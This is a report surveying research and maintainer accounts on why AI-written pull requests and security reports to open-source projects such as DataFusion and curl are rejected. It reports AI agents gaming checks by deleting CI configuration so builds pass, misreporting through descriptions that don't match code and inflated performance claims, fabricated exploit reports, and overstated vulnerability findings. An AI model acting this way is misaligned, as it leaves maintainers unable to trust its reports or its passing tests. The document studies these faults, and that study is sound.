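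The study counts all breaches of AI policy together, though the policies differ. Click's maintainers don't allow AI at all, while the maintainers of transformers bar it for a first contribution. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, a code-checking tool, accept AI-written code but want a person to write the description. When they reject a change under that rule, they are objecting to how the contributor presented the work, which is at least part of what an agent has to judge.

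Maintainers in the older samples rarely gave distrust of AI as a reason for rejection. Nakashima and colleagues found that only one of 545 rejections cited a lack of confidence in AI-generated code. The contrast with Raskin and colleagues' sample arises partly because they searched for pull requests that maintainers had already labelled as AI slop. Timing also contributes, because most of the dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked date from 2026, after the period that AIDev's curated subset covers. Few contributors in that subset could have broken a written AI policy, so the older studies may understate how often maintainers now reject a change because of how it was made.

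The reasons in the AIDev samples more often concern workflow. Ehsani and colleagues counted 142 duplicates, a quarter of the rejections they could read. Abujadallah and colleagues found 53 closures for inactivity and 18 for superseded work. Another 26 failed because of a problem on the provider's side, such as the agent becoming unreachable or hitting a usage limit. Peralta and colleagues attributed 110 of 353 rejections (31%) to workflow, which includes duplicates, inactivity and pull requests opened only as tests.

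### Why the studies' categories disagree

The studies disagree even when they sample the same dataset, mainly because they count different things as a reason. Nakashima and colleagues looked for an explanation in the discussion. Peralta and colleagues also counted failing automated checks as a sign that the agent had failed, even if nobody mentioned them. A pull request that failed its tests and was closed without comment could be "unknown" in the first study and an "agentic failure" in the second. This probably explains much of the gap between 69% and 33%.

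The studies also classify the same events differently. Ehsani and colleagues call a pull request abandoned if it lapses without human attention, and include it in their 228 cases without meaningful review. Abujadallah and colleagues separate closures for inactivity from the 151 cases with no clear reason. Merging those two categories would raise their figure from 49% to 67%. If a maintainer prefers another solution, the rejection may count as a duplicate, an alternative, superseded work or a wrong approach. Abujadallah and colleagues labelled one rejection "wrong approach" because the maintainer had written "went a different way", which doesn't necessarily mean the agent's approach was wrong.

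The mix of agents also matters. Codex dominates AIDev's curated subset, but it wrote only a fifth of the rejected agent changes that Nakashima and colleagues read, the same share as Claude Code. Abujadallah and colleagues read none from Codex.

One of the filters is hard to interpret. Peralta and colleagues say they excluded pull requests without human comments, yet they describe many of their unknown cases as closed without comments. The filter removed only 1,249 of 11,048 pull requests. It may have removed only those with comments solely from bots, while keeping those with no comments at all.

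Classifying rejections also takes interpretation. Abujadallah and colleagues' two readers disagreed on 93 of the 306 bug fixes, and a third reader settled those cases. Ehsani and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately on their first 50 cases. They revised the categories and agreed much better on the next batch. They then labelled the remaining 500 separately, so most cases in that sample had only one reader.

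### What silence can mean

Raskin and colleagues suspect that maintainers often give no reason because they are tired of handling so many AI-written pull requests. They also suggest that a project may have a policy of not replying, or that its maintainers may discuss these cases in private. The policy explanation is plausible, since the countermeasure that projects' written rules mention most often is closing a pull request with little or no review.

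Sometimes no maintainer decided to reject the change. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, notes that many agents' pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works on the project. That developer can try an agent on a task, dislike the result and close the request without needing to explain why. Nakashima and colleagues saw contributors open and close their own requests on the same day without discussion. Another 16 of the 545 agent rejections were openly experiments. Devin's inactivity timer can also close a request without a maintainer's decision. Qi and colleagues describe a change Devin proposed to the scheduling program Cal.com, which received no comments for nearly nine days. Devin then posted its inactivity message, and the request closed one second later.

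A change rejected without explanation can also have a real fault. Qi and colleagues tested this by trying to re-run a sample of 30 rejected performance fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement. They got 23 to run and timed the code before and after each change. Only 6 delivered at least half of the claimed improvement, 4 delivered less than that, and 13 showed no improvement or made performance worse. One change to Opteryx, a database query engine, ran 80 times slower on a table of 1,000 rows. Many of these patches deserved rejection on their merits, though the maintainers may have had other reasons.

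The experiment doesn't show that the maintainers knew about the hidden faults. Only 3% of the rejection threads contain a request for a measurement, and the sample was not limited to silent rejections. The tests were also rough. The researchers ran each version three times, and an AI agent had to construct the workload for 16 of the 23 fixes. Some merged fixes also didn't produce the claimed improvement when the researchers re-ran them under a different procedure, so a hidden fault can't by itself explain why a maintainer closed one request and merged another.

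Researchers could drop the cases with no explanation and study the rest. Nakashima and colleagues offer rules for doing so, such as removing pull requests that their own authors closed within a week. The resulting sample is cleaner but less representative, because the remaining rejections come disproportionately from maintainers who had the time and inclination to explain, and perhaps from patches good enough to be worth discussing.

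### How many rejections are evidence about the change?

The reasons that count as evidence about the change are that it is wrong, incomplete, inadequately tested, badly designed, the wrong size or not worth having. Failed automated checks also count if the change caused the failure. Regrouping the studies' categories this way gives the following shares.

| Study | Rejections with a fault in the change on record | Share |
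|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | 126 of 353 | 36% |
| Raskin and colleagues | at most 577 of 1,779 | 32% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 173 of 562 | 31% |
| Qi and colleagues | about 96 of 480 | 20% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 54 of 306 | 18% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 30 of 545 | 6% |

The slop figure is a maximum because one pull request can have several faults. If the transformers and click projects are excluded, the maximum rises to 48%, so in most of the affected projects a maintainer who flags slop is fairly likely to say what is wrong with it.

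Failed checks account for 99 of the 173 cases in the study by Ehsani and colleagues and 21 of the 54 in the study by Abujadallah and colleagues. Without them, the two studies' shares fall to 13% and 11%. A failed check is often good evidence about a patch but weaker evidence of why a maintainer refused it. Abujadallah and colleagues also found that some failures came from the test infrastructure.

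Counting duplicates could instead raise the shares, from 31% to 56% in the study by Ehsani and colleagues. Rejecting a duplicate doesn't mean its code was bad, but an agent that repeats finished work has misjudged whether to act. However, some of the "duplicates" in that study were superseded by a later pull request, which the agent could not have known about. In the slop study, which counts the two situations separately, maintainers cited work already finished or under way 94 times and a superseding pull request only 12 times.

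Nakashima and colleagues found a fault on record for 10 of the 109 rejected human changes (9%), compared with 6% of the rejected agent changes. The numbers are small, but there is no sign in them that maintainers were more likely to name a fault when an agent had written the rejected change.

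## Which faults of judgment do the stated reasons describe?

The fault maintainers most often name in an AI-written change is that nobody needed it or that someone had already made it. Both are mistakes about whether to act, and the evidence for them is stronger than for mistakes in the other four decisions that make up judgment. Those other mistakes, from most to least evidence, are misreading the problem, being too sure of the result, misinforming the reviewer and changing too much.

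Researchers have not sorted the reasons by fault of judgment. Raskin and colleagues used 24 codes in their slop study, and Abujadallah and colleagues found 14 reasons for rejecting bug fixes. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, spent about 100 person-hours reading 326 unmerged fixes and identified 12 reasons. The table below regroups the codes from the slop study, Ehsani and colleagues' study of 562 rejections, and Abujadallah and colleagues' study of 306 bug fixes.

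| Decision | Slop pull requests | Agents' rejected pull requests | Agents' rejected bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to act | Pointless 92, duplicate 76, speculative 46, already fixed 18, issue assigned or still under discussion 15, trivial 5 | Duplicate 142, unwanted feature 24 | Low priority 3 |
| What the problem is | Incorrect fix 64 | Incorrect 19, incomplete 15 | Incorrect 17, another approach preferred 8, misunderstood 2, incomplete 2 |
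| How sure to be | Missing verification 67, failed build 42 | Failed checks 99 | Failed checks 21, broke other code 1 |
| What to tell the reviewer | Inconsistent changes 49 | Reviewer's instructions not followed 9, wrong description 7 | None |
| How much to change | Wrong size 37 | None | None |

The slop figures cover only the reasons maintainers gave. About a quarter of the faults maintainers named in that study don't fit any row. In 122 cases a maintainer pointed to something specific in the change and said it made no sense, which could be a failure in any of the five decisions. Maintainers called another 36 changes low quality and suspected 3 of being malicious. Raskin and colleagues also warn that people explain their decisions after the fact, and may prefer to give a respectable reason rather than a hunch.

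Some of these faults may be just as common in people's work. Nakashima and colleagues make the only direct comparison, using 545 rejected pull requests from agents and 109 from people.

| Recorded reason | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Another solution chosen | 50 (9.2%) | 17 (15.6%) |
| Too large | 8 (1.5%) | 0 |
| Bugs or broken compatibility | 6 (1.1%) | 1 (0.9%) |
| No added value | 6 (1.1%) | 0 |
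| Poor design | 5 (0.9%) | 6 (5.5%) |
| Not in the community's interest | 4 (0.7%) | 3 (2.8%) |

Most of these counts are so small that one or two more human cases would change the results. The people in the sample were also not necessarily newcomers, who would be the fairest comparison for an agent that has never seen the project.

### Whether to act

One of the 92 pointless changes edited deprecated code in vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers. A project plans to stop using its deprecated code, so improving it has little lasting benefit. Another only changed the formatting of code in GmsCore, part of a free replacement for Google's Android services.

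A speculative change guards against a failure that never happens in practice, or adds a feature nobody has discussed. In one pull request to the transformers library, the contributor relied on static analysis, in which a tool scans code for possible faults without running it. Such a tool might warn that a value could be missing, even though an earlier line guarantees that it is there. A patch that checks for the missing value will pass every test and look careful. But the check never does anything, and whoever edits the code next has to work out why it is there.

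Andrew Lamb, the DataFusion maintainer, describes the same fault in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). He still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but "solves a problem nobody has". One account opened 12 pull requests to DataFusion in under three hours. The project now allows contributors without write access only three open pull requests at a time, partly to make them choose the ones that matter most.

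Duplicates are the largest group in the sample that Ehsani and colleagues read, and the second largest in the slop study. In *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, Saucer (2026), a DataFusion contributor, describes getting three pull requests for the same DataFusion problem in one day, all unedited AI output. Saucer adds that anyone on the project could have given the issue to an agent just as easily. By that reasoning, even the best of the three patches saved the project little work, since the hard part was checking it.

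An agent could often have found out that its work was unnecessary. Open pull requests, closed issues and the names of people assigned to an issue are public. A search of the project's pages might have revealed up to 109 of the 252 reasons in this group (duplicates, issues already fixed, and issues assigned to someone or still under discussion). An agent that starts work at the same time as two others may find no duplicate at first, but it can search again before submitting.

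It is harder to look up whether a change is worth having. Lamb gives priority to contributors who use the software, because they "have the context to identify useful changes". Someone who runs DataFusion every day knows which queries are too slow, but an agent with only the code and the list of issues may have no way to tell. So the agents behind many of the pointless and speculative changes may have lacked the information they needed. They could still have asked before writing the patch, or tried to reproduce the supposed failure.

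People make these mistakes too. Lamb notes that all three problems in the December post, including solving a problem nobody has, are common in entirely human-written pull requests. Nakashima and colleagues compared rejected changes and found that maintainers had more often chosen another solution when a person wrote the change. The reason "no added value" appears only among rejections of agents' changes, but "not in the community's interest" means nearly the same thing, and together the two account for 1.8% of rejections of agents' changes and 2.8% of rejections of people's.

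This evidence shows that the fault is common in AI-written contributions, but not that agents are more prone to it than people. It ranks first because maintainers named it most often in both the 2025 sample of agents' work and the mostly 2026 slop sample, and because much of it is easy to verify. Bug fixes are an exception, with only three rejected as low priority, but most projects want their bugs fixed.

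### What the problem is

Raskin and colleagues define an incorrect fix as one that does not fix the underlying problem. One of the 64 was a change to freqtrade, a cryptocurrency trading program, that was based on wrong assumptions. Lamb's December post describes a longer-running case, in which several contributors patched symptoms of the same problem in DataFusion.

The patches concerned subqueries, which are queries nested inside other queries. Suppose a shop wants a list of its customers with the number of orders each has placed. The inner query counts one customer's orders, and running it once per customer would be slow. A database engine therefore tries to rewrite the request as a join, which matches two tables in one operation. A simple rewrite would group the orders by customer, count each group and attach the counts to the list of customers. But a customer with no orders has no group,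 so that customer disappears from the list or gets a blank instead of a zero. The engine needs a rule for this case, and rewriting other kinds of subquery can go wrong in other ways.

DataFusion could not handle some kinds of subquery. Different contributors sent patches that each added a special case for some new query. According to Lamb, each patch "opened a bunch of bugs that produced wrong results". A wrong result can do more harm than an error message because the user may not notice it. The maintainers stopped accepting these patches and are working on a design for the general case.

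Each author started with a query that failed and made it work, so a test of that query could well have passed. The problem was how DataFusion plans subqueries in general, and each author mistook it for a problem with one query. An agent might have been able to see this, because a search for earlier work on subqueries would probably have turned up the design discussion in issue 5492. That issue is much older than the patch Lamb links to, number 26558, since GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence.

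Saucer is experienced and has access to some of the best models on the market, but still frequently has to correct an agent that "hallucinates about the solution or solves the wrong problem". A newcomer's carelessness can't explain these errors. However, Saucer doesn't give a figure for how often they happen, or say how often a human colleague would need the same correction.

Sometimes the issue itself is wrong. Saucer has agents open issues for follow-up work but doesn't trust those issues later, because the original analysis may have been mistaken. An agent that accepts a mistaken analysis will solve the wrong problem, however well it codes. Saucer advises contributors to find out why the software fails before asking an agent for a fix, since reproducing a failure doesn't reveal its cause.

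The older studies give some idea of whether agents had the information they needed. Ehsani and colleagues' category for incorrect work includes changes that solve the wrong problem "despite a correct task description", so in those cases the agent had been told what to do. Nakashima and colleagues found only 2 rejections out of 545 in which an agent could not reach something it needed, such as private data or another repository.

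Abujadallah and colleagues conclude from the rejected fixes they studied that agents need more guidance. They recommend that developers suggest an approach and list the approaches they would not accept. This would probably help, though they didn't test it. It would also leave much of the judgment to the developer, who would have to work out the right approach before the agent began.

As with unneeded changes, there is no sign that people do better than AI. Lamb says that solving the wrong problem and patching a symptom are common in human work too. Nakashima and colleagues found that bugs or broken compatibility were the reason for about 1% of rejections of both AI and human contributions, and that poor design was more often the reason for rejecting human ones.

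### How sure to be

One slop pull request to Uptime Kuma, a tool that monitors websites, removed the project's CI configuration to make the build pass. Another, to the transformers library, edited the automated workflow for the same purpose. Projects on GitHub usually keep their CI configuration in files alongside the code, so a pull request can change the checks as well as the code. When a test fails, a contributor can repair the code or explain why the test is wrong. Deleting the configuration also makes the failure go away, but the reviewer then learns nothing from the passing build.

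Whoever made these changes treated a passing build as the goal, though it is useful only as evidence that the code works. This goes beyond overconfidence, because it removes the evidence that could have corrected the mistake. Raskin and colleagues suggest that such cases may show a lack of control over AI agents. They classified both changes as making no sense, so neither is among the 42 failed builds in the table.

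Those 42 are more ordinary. They include code that did not compile, submitted to the desktop application framework Electron, and a change that failed automated checks (CI), submitted to Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs. GitHub lets contributors mark unfinished work as a draft, so asking for a review implies that the work is ready. A failed build shows that it wasn't, and if the contributor could have reproduced the failure beforehand, it suggests that nobody checked.

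A pull request that fails a check can still be merged. Ehsani and colleagues estimate that each additional failed check lowers the odds of merging by about 15%, with the size of the change and the amount of review held constant. At the average merge rate in their data, 71%, one failed check would reduce a pull request's chance of being merged to about 68%.

In the 67 cases of missing verification, the contribution came without proof that it worked. Maintainers of Refined GitHub, a browser extension, wanted a screenshot, and those of vLLM wanted evidence of testing. Counting rejections probably understates how common this fault is, because maintainers sometimes fix it themselves. Peralta and colleagues found that 56 of 364 merged agent pull requests (15.4%) had needed feedback or commits from a reviewer. Reviewers commonly helped with missing tests, CI settings or the project's conventions,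 and less often with what the code was meant to do.

Newer agents may have largely solved the problem of inadequate tests. Lamb (2026) writes in *Transcript Testing* in November that AI tools have put an end to them, and reports seeing none in any pull request for six months. Many of the slop study's pull requests date from those months, and the two accounts may differ because they cover different projects. They also measure different things, since the slop study's category includes missing screenshots and other proof of a working feature that tests can't supply.

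Human newcomers share this fault. Lamb recalls that reviewers used to check people's work routinely for adequate tests, and that "often there was not" enough coverage. Nakashima and colleagues have no category for missing tests or failed checks, so their comparison can't show which group is worse.

An agent can usually run a project's tests before submitting a pull request and read the CI results afterwards. Abujadallah and colleagues argue that agents often lack instructions on how to configure and run the tests, which is plausible for projects with unusual setups. Missing instructions explain a first failed build better than they explain a pull request that stays open with its build still failing, because by then the CI results are public.

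Maintainers complained about verification and failed builds more often than about misread problems. These complaints are weaker evidence of poor judgment, because a failed build may result from the testing environment or a simple coding error and is little indication of how sure the agent was. Inflated claims are more direct evidence of overconfidence, but maintainers seldom check them. For example, the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran brought no improvement.

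### What to tell the reviewer

The description of a pull request to pandas, a data-analysis library, did not match its code. The slop study's 49 inconsistent changes include mismatches like this one and changes whose parts contradict each other. On one of the bug fixes that Abujadallah and colleagues read, the maintainer wrote, "this PR is not doing what it says".

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for this fault in 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev. They scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change (L), whether the pull request really modified the types of file it mentioned (F) and whether its wording fitted the type of task (T). The overall score is

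score = 0.3 L + 0.4 F + 0.3 T

and a score below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch. Suppose a description promises new tests, but the pull request touches no test file. If it gets 0 for file types and full marks otherwise, its score is 0.6, just low enough to be flagged. A description that fails only on length gets 0.7 and passes. The measure is therefore most sensitive to false claims about which files changed.

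It flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. Maintainers merged 28.3% of these, compared with 80.0% of the others. Merging the flagged ones took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 hours for the others.

Most of that difference comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and had only 8 of them merged. Without Copilot, the merge rates are 62% for flagged pull requests and about 82% for the rest, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20. The difference in time also depends on a few extreme cases. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 flagged pull requests that were merged. Those 112 took about 34 hours on average, and the other three must have been very slow.

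Many of Copilot's mismatches may be unfinished work rather than false reports. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request isn't empty and to look out for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some agents had published a plan and never finished the work. A maintainer closes an empty pull request because there is nothing to merge, not because its description is misleading. Pull requests with mismatches were still merged less often after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but their measure of mismatches is rough. When they tested it on 600 hand-labelled pull requests, about a quarter of those it flagged were not clear mismatches, and it missed 45% of the real ones.

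They also read 432 pull requests whose descriptions partly or completely mismatched the code. In 45.4%, the description promised changes that were not in the code. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was a placeholder or boilerplate. Omissions may be the most harmful, because a reviewer who looks for a promised test will notice it's missing, but has no reason to look for a change that nobody mentioned.

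A description can also be accurate but still hard to use. Lamb describes a DataFusion pull request full of what the December post calls "wall-of-text obfuscation comments". Over several rounds of review, Lamb asked the contributor to read these comments and explain them in their own words, and the number of added lines fell from 1,526 to 1,164. This suggests that about a quarter of the original was unnecessary, though some of the removed lines may have been code rather than comments.

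Saucer asks contributors to rewrite the description themselves and to leave their wrong turns visible in the commit history. In Saucer's experience, a pull request with a single commit usually means that the author posted an agent's output without evaluating it. Checking for a single commit may work in DataFusion, but it is a poor test elsewhere. The typical slop pull request has one commit, but so did the typical pull request in the baseline that Raskin and colleagues use, a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools.

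An agent should be able to describe a change accurately, because it wrote the code and can read it again. The main exception is a session that breaks off halfway. The evidence for this fault is limited. Serious mismatches between descriptions and code were rare, much of the difference in merge rates came from Copilot, and Gong and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison. Earlier researchers found similar mismatches in people's commit messages.

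### How much to change

Maintainers gave the size of a change as a reason 37 times in the slop study, but that count includes opposite faults. One pull request to Meson, a tool for building software, was too big for a person to review, while one to vLLM was too narrow to be of interest.

Slop tends to add code. Of the pull requests in the study, 94.1% added more lines than they deleted, and the typical one added 33 and deleted 2. Raskin and colleagues give no equivalent figure for people, and new features and tests naturally add lines, so these numbers may not reflect a habit of adding code instead of simplifying it. The typical slop pull request changes two files, the same as in the baseline from before AI tools. Only a minority sprawl, with about one in twenty adding more than 1,250 lines.

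Size is also only modestly related to rejection. Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged agent pull requests tended to be larger than merged ones. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged request, the unmerged one would be larger a little under 60% of the time. One maintainer in their sample wrote, "This is a LOT to review", and asked for smaller pull requests.

Nakashima and colleagues found eight pull requests by agents that were rejected as too large, and none by people. Seven of the eight came from Claude Code, so the result may reflect that tool, or how people used it in 2025, more than agents in general. In one of the eight, the contributor apologised and promised to split up the work. The lack of human cases is weak evidence of a difference, because if people had the same rate, a sample of 109 would still contain none about one time in five.

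The case for this fault depends more on a single DataFusion pull request, which shrank from more than 1,200 lines of changes to 191 before the maintainers merged it. It concerned Parquet, a file format that stores tables in blocks called row groups. A Parquet file can include a Bloom filter for each column of a row group, a compact summary that shows whether a value is definitely absent or may be present. If someone asks for rows where column a is 999, and the filter rules out 999, the program can skip the whole row group.

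The pull request changed how DataFusion reads these filters. One of its tests queries for rows where `a` is 999 and `b` is 100. The filter for `a` rules out every row group, so the program should never read the filter for `b`, which saves time. To check this, the test builds a small file, runs this query and two others, and compares internal counters, such as the number of bytes read. The test is 117 lines long, and the four tests in the first version totaled about 400.

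Lamb's *Transcript Testing* calls these tests excellent by the standards of human-written pull requests, and Lamb's own agent approved them. But Lamb needed to know which parts of the file the program read before and after the change. Working that out from the counters meant going through 400 lines, mostly setup unrelated to the change. So Lamb and another contributor wrote a new kind of test that records each read in words, such as "Read Parquet footer", and compares the record with an expected one.

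The waste was probably smaller than the drop from 1,200 lines to 191 suggests, because the new kind of test came in a separate pull request. The final version was still much easier to check. The author's agent, if there was one, could have seen how long its tests were and guessed that a reviewer of this change would care about what the program reads. It could not have used the readable format, because the project did not have it yet.

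Too many tests is also the fault that Lamb most clearly presents as new. Pull requests written by people often had too few tests, but AI-written ones now include hundreds of lines of them. Lamb suspects that reviewers often skim or skip these tests, and admits to skipping them occasionally.

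## Is the missing judgment the model's or the person's?

Both the model and the person are at fault, though it is seldom clear from a single rejected change how much each is to blame. Writing far too much and calling ordinary bugs security holes are the faults most clearly due to the models, because both appear even when a company that makes the models runs them. Taking the shortest route to a passing test is probably the models' fault too. But people could have stopped many of the invented bugs and broken patches by checking the output before they sent it.

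A pull request to Uptime Kuma removed the project's CI configuration to make the build pass. In a case like this, a maintainer can't tell whether the agent came up with the change itself, the person asked only for a passing build, or nobody checked the result.

In an interview for *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman describes giving an AI tool "a really stupid prompt" and getting 60 fixes. About a third were wrong, and the rest needed cleaning up. Someone who forwarded all 60 would send maintainers about 20 bad patches. Someone who caught 18 of those and kept all the good ones would send 42 patches, 2 of them bad. Checking would cut the share of bad patches from about 33% to about 5%, with the same model and the same prompt.

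Three comparisons would help to separate the model's effect from the person's. Differences in results come from the people when they all use the same model, and from the models when one person uses several. If an agent works with nobody directing it, any poor judgment can't be a user's. Blind reviews of benchmark patches come close to the last two comparisons, but they leave out the choice of what to work on. Evidence about that choice comes from projects where the people, the model or the amount of human direction changed more than the other two.

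### Good and bad AI reports at curl

The longest public record comes from curl, the data-transfer tool, and mostly concerns security reports rather than pull requests. A security report claims that the code has a flaw an attacker could use. It tests the sender's judgment about whether to act and how sure to be, but not about how much code to change.

*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a security report that curl received in May 2025. The report claimed a "novel exploit" in the handling of HTTP/3, a network protocol, and included apparent debugger output. The function it named did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. A model had presumably invented both, but the sender could have caught the error by searching the code for the function's name.

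Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimated that the share of reports describing a real security flaw had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. The project paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg suspected that people were sending reports for the money. Curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. AI was not the only source of bad reports, as Stenberg (2025) also complained of "human slop" in *Death by a thousand slops*.

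Useful AI-assisted reports were arriving in the same months. Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*, dates the first to August 2025, when Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability. In September a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent a list of more than 200 potential issues, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. The maintainers merged about 50 fixes from that list. One of the bugs reported in those weeks, a memory leak, had gone unnoticed for over a decade. Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle sent further lists. According to Stenberg's weekly email of October 17, 2025, the two tools had produced 809 potential issues, of which about 15% were confirmed problems that curl had fixed.

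About six in seven of those issues led to no fix, yet the maintainers were still grateful. Few of the issues were obviously false, and many of the rest were too minor to bother with. The senders listed them as potential problems, whereas Stenberg complained that people chasing the bounty labelled every report critical. The maintainers' reactions therefore differed partly because of how certain the senders sounded.

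Rogers and Fort used specialised analysers, while Stenberg describes the careless senders as people who ask ChatGPT to find a security problem. Because the tools differed as well as the people, the evidence doesn't show that skilled and careless people were getting different results from the same tools. Stenberg (2026) notes in *High-Quality Chaos* that reporters rarely name the tool they used, so nobody can sort the reports by model afterwards either. Curl had tried asking reporters to declare AI use on the submission form, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it.

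Stenberg's explanation has shifted. In his October 2025 post, he concluded that "one AI is not necessarily like the other AI", which attributes the difference to the tools. In his February 2026 talk, as Brockmeier describes it, he blamed humans for sending off whatever a tool gives them because it is easy.

### Why the slop stopped

The end of the bounty may explain why the bad reports largely disappeared in spring 2026, but the timing fits poorly. Stenberg reported in his weekly email on February 12 that submissions had fallen since the payments stopped, but that AI slop was already reaching the new inbox. Curl went back to its old reporting platform on March 1, still without rewards. By late April the reports were mostly very high quality, and almost all showed signs of AI help. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of Stenberg's post, puts the share confirmed as vulnerabilities at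 15–16%, close to the one in six that Stenberg remembered from before the slop. The volume had also grown. In May, Willison (2026) quoted a post in which Stenberg put it at more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025.

Someone asked Stenberg what curl had done to bring this about. The reply, under the username bagder, was "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That overlooks the end of curl's bounty, but other projects' experience supports the part about tools. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from Firefox, git, Django and many other projects said they had seen the same trend. Kroah-Hartman said of the kernel's security reports, "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched." The end of curl's bounty can't explain the improvement in the kernel's reports.

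Kroah-Hartman did not know why the reports had improved. AI Beat (2026) quotes two guesses, that many tools had improved or that more people had started looking. An influx of skilled people would explain why good reports increased, but not why bad ones vanished. The careless senders must have either given up or started getting better output. Some probably gave up at curl, which had stopped paying for reports. But the change happened across many projects at once, so better tools seem the more likely explanation. If so, the models were responsible for a good part of the earlier slop.

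Checking seems to have mattered more before the change. In an earlier post, Kroah-Hartman, writing as gregkh, said the kernel received about one false AI report a week. He also mentioned one real bug found with AI, which its finders had verified before reporting it and for which they supplied a patch. By May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, said the tools had become good enough for a lot of people. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel* reports his estimate that the last two releases contained about 20% more commits than earlier ones. Those commits are accepted work, but AI may not account for all of the increase.

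The patches that come with reports to curl have improved too. In February 2026 Stenberg said that AI-written fixes were "never good". In November, some of the fixes attached to a batch of AI reports were almost exactly what curl needed, though more often a person still had to work out the fix.

### A scan with almost nobody in between

That November batch comes close to showing what a model does without a user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers a service that scans important open source projects for vulnerabilities, and a curl maintainer enrolled the project in late October. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the automated email that arrived on November 5 and disclosed "45 security vulnerabilities".

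| Curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Real bug, but no vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but only 5 (11%) were vulnerabilities, as the email had called them. One finding was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Of the scanner's reports, 80% turned out to be just bugs, compared with about 43% of the ordinary reports curl received earlier in 2026.

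Some of that gap reflects a change at curl, which had recently tightened its criteria for the lowest grade of vulnerability. The scanner had put 44 of the 45 in that grade, so it wasn't claiming that they were severe. Stenberg also says that human reporters are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. Still, this model overstated its findings even without a careless user passing them on to the maintainers.

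AI reports are long because models tend to write hundreds of lines. Stenberg finds the reports excessively long even when the issue is simple, including those from Anthropic. In a good report, a person writes a short opening paragraph on the problem and puts the full text below it. Any sender could do that, so the person shares the blame when that paragraph is missing.

The same scanner also contributed to one of curl's best reports of the year. In September Luna Tong, a researcher at Anthropic, used it to find a flaw that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Curl rated the flaw high severity, a rating it had given only two others since 2021, and Stenberg called the report "awesome". Setting this report beside the November scan nearly compares one tool with and without an expert. The result with the expert was far better, as one would expect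 if Tong chose which finding to report and wrote it up carefully. But this is a single case, and curl had already fixed that flaw by November, so the later scan had less to find.

Aisle's record supports the same conclusion. Its engineers have spent about a year using AI tools to search curl for vulnerabilities, and 35 of their findings have been published as vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual has found. Stenberg credits the accuracy of their findings partly to "a team of skilled humans".

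### How much people repair before a merge

If people repair agents' work before it is merged, merge rates overstate what the models can do alone. Reviewers had visibly helped with about 15% of the merged agent pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read. In half of these, the reviewer gave feedback and the agent made the changes, and in the other half the reviewer committed changes directly.

That average hides enormous differences between agents.

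| Agent | Merged pull requests read | Reviewer helped |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 49 | 29 (59.2%) |
| Devin | 107 | 25 (23.4%) |
| Cursor | 33 | 1 (3.0%) |
| Codex | 167 | 1 (0.6%) |
| Claude Code | 8 | 0 |

The table records corrections to Copilot's work a hundred times as often as to Codex's, but much of that difference probably comes from where people made the corrections rather than how many they made. A developer can try Codex in private, fix or discard the result, and open a pull request only when satisfied. Copilot often works in a pull request from the start, where everyone can see the corrections. The researchers warn against comparing agents directly, because the projects' review practices differ too.

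An older study controls better for differences between contributors. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 to 567 that the same developers made in the same projects without the Claude Code label. A difference between the two groups can't be explained by AI users being less skilled or less trusted than other contributors.

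| | With Claude Code | Without the label |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged ones revised after the first commit | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| Typical lines added | 48 | 24 |
| More than one purpose | 39.9% | 12.2% |
| Typical length of description | 355 words | 56 words |

The gap in revisions is small enough to be chance. The 45.1% covers any commit after the first, including the author's own, although the paper presents it as work that reviewers required. Claude was credited with some of the later commits in 41.1% of the revised pull requests, so the figure doesn't measure how often a person had to fix Claude's work. It is three times the figure from Peralta and colleagues, probably mainly because of this broader count. Bug fixes were the most common kind of revision, present in 47.7% of the revised pull requests, followed by documentation updates and code restructuring.

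The merge rates differ by more than chance would explain, which suggests that Claude Code's work was slightly less acceptable than what its users wrote themselves. But the developers chose which jobs to give it. They used it more for tests, documentation and restructuring, and may have tried it on jobs they cared less about. Some of the unlabelled pull requests may also have involved AI.

The clearest result is the length of the descriptions. The same developers wrote 56 words on their own and submitted 355 with Claude Code. They could have cut the text and evidently didn't, but the tool produced that length by default. Stenberg made the same complaint about newer models a year and a half later.

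### The same maintainer with newer agents

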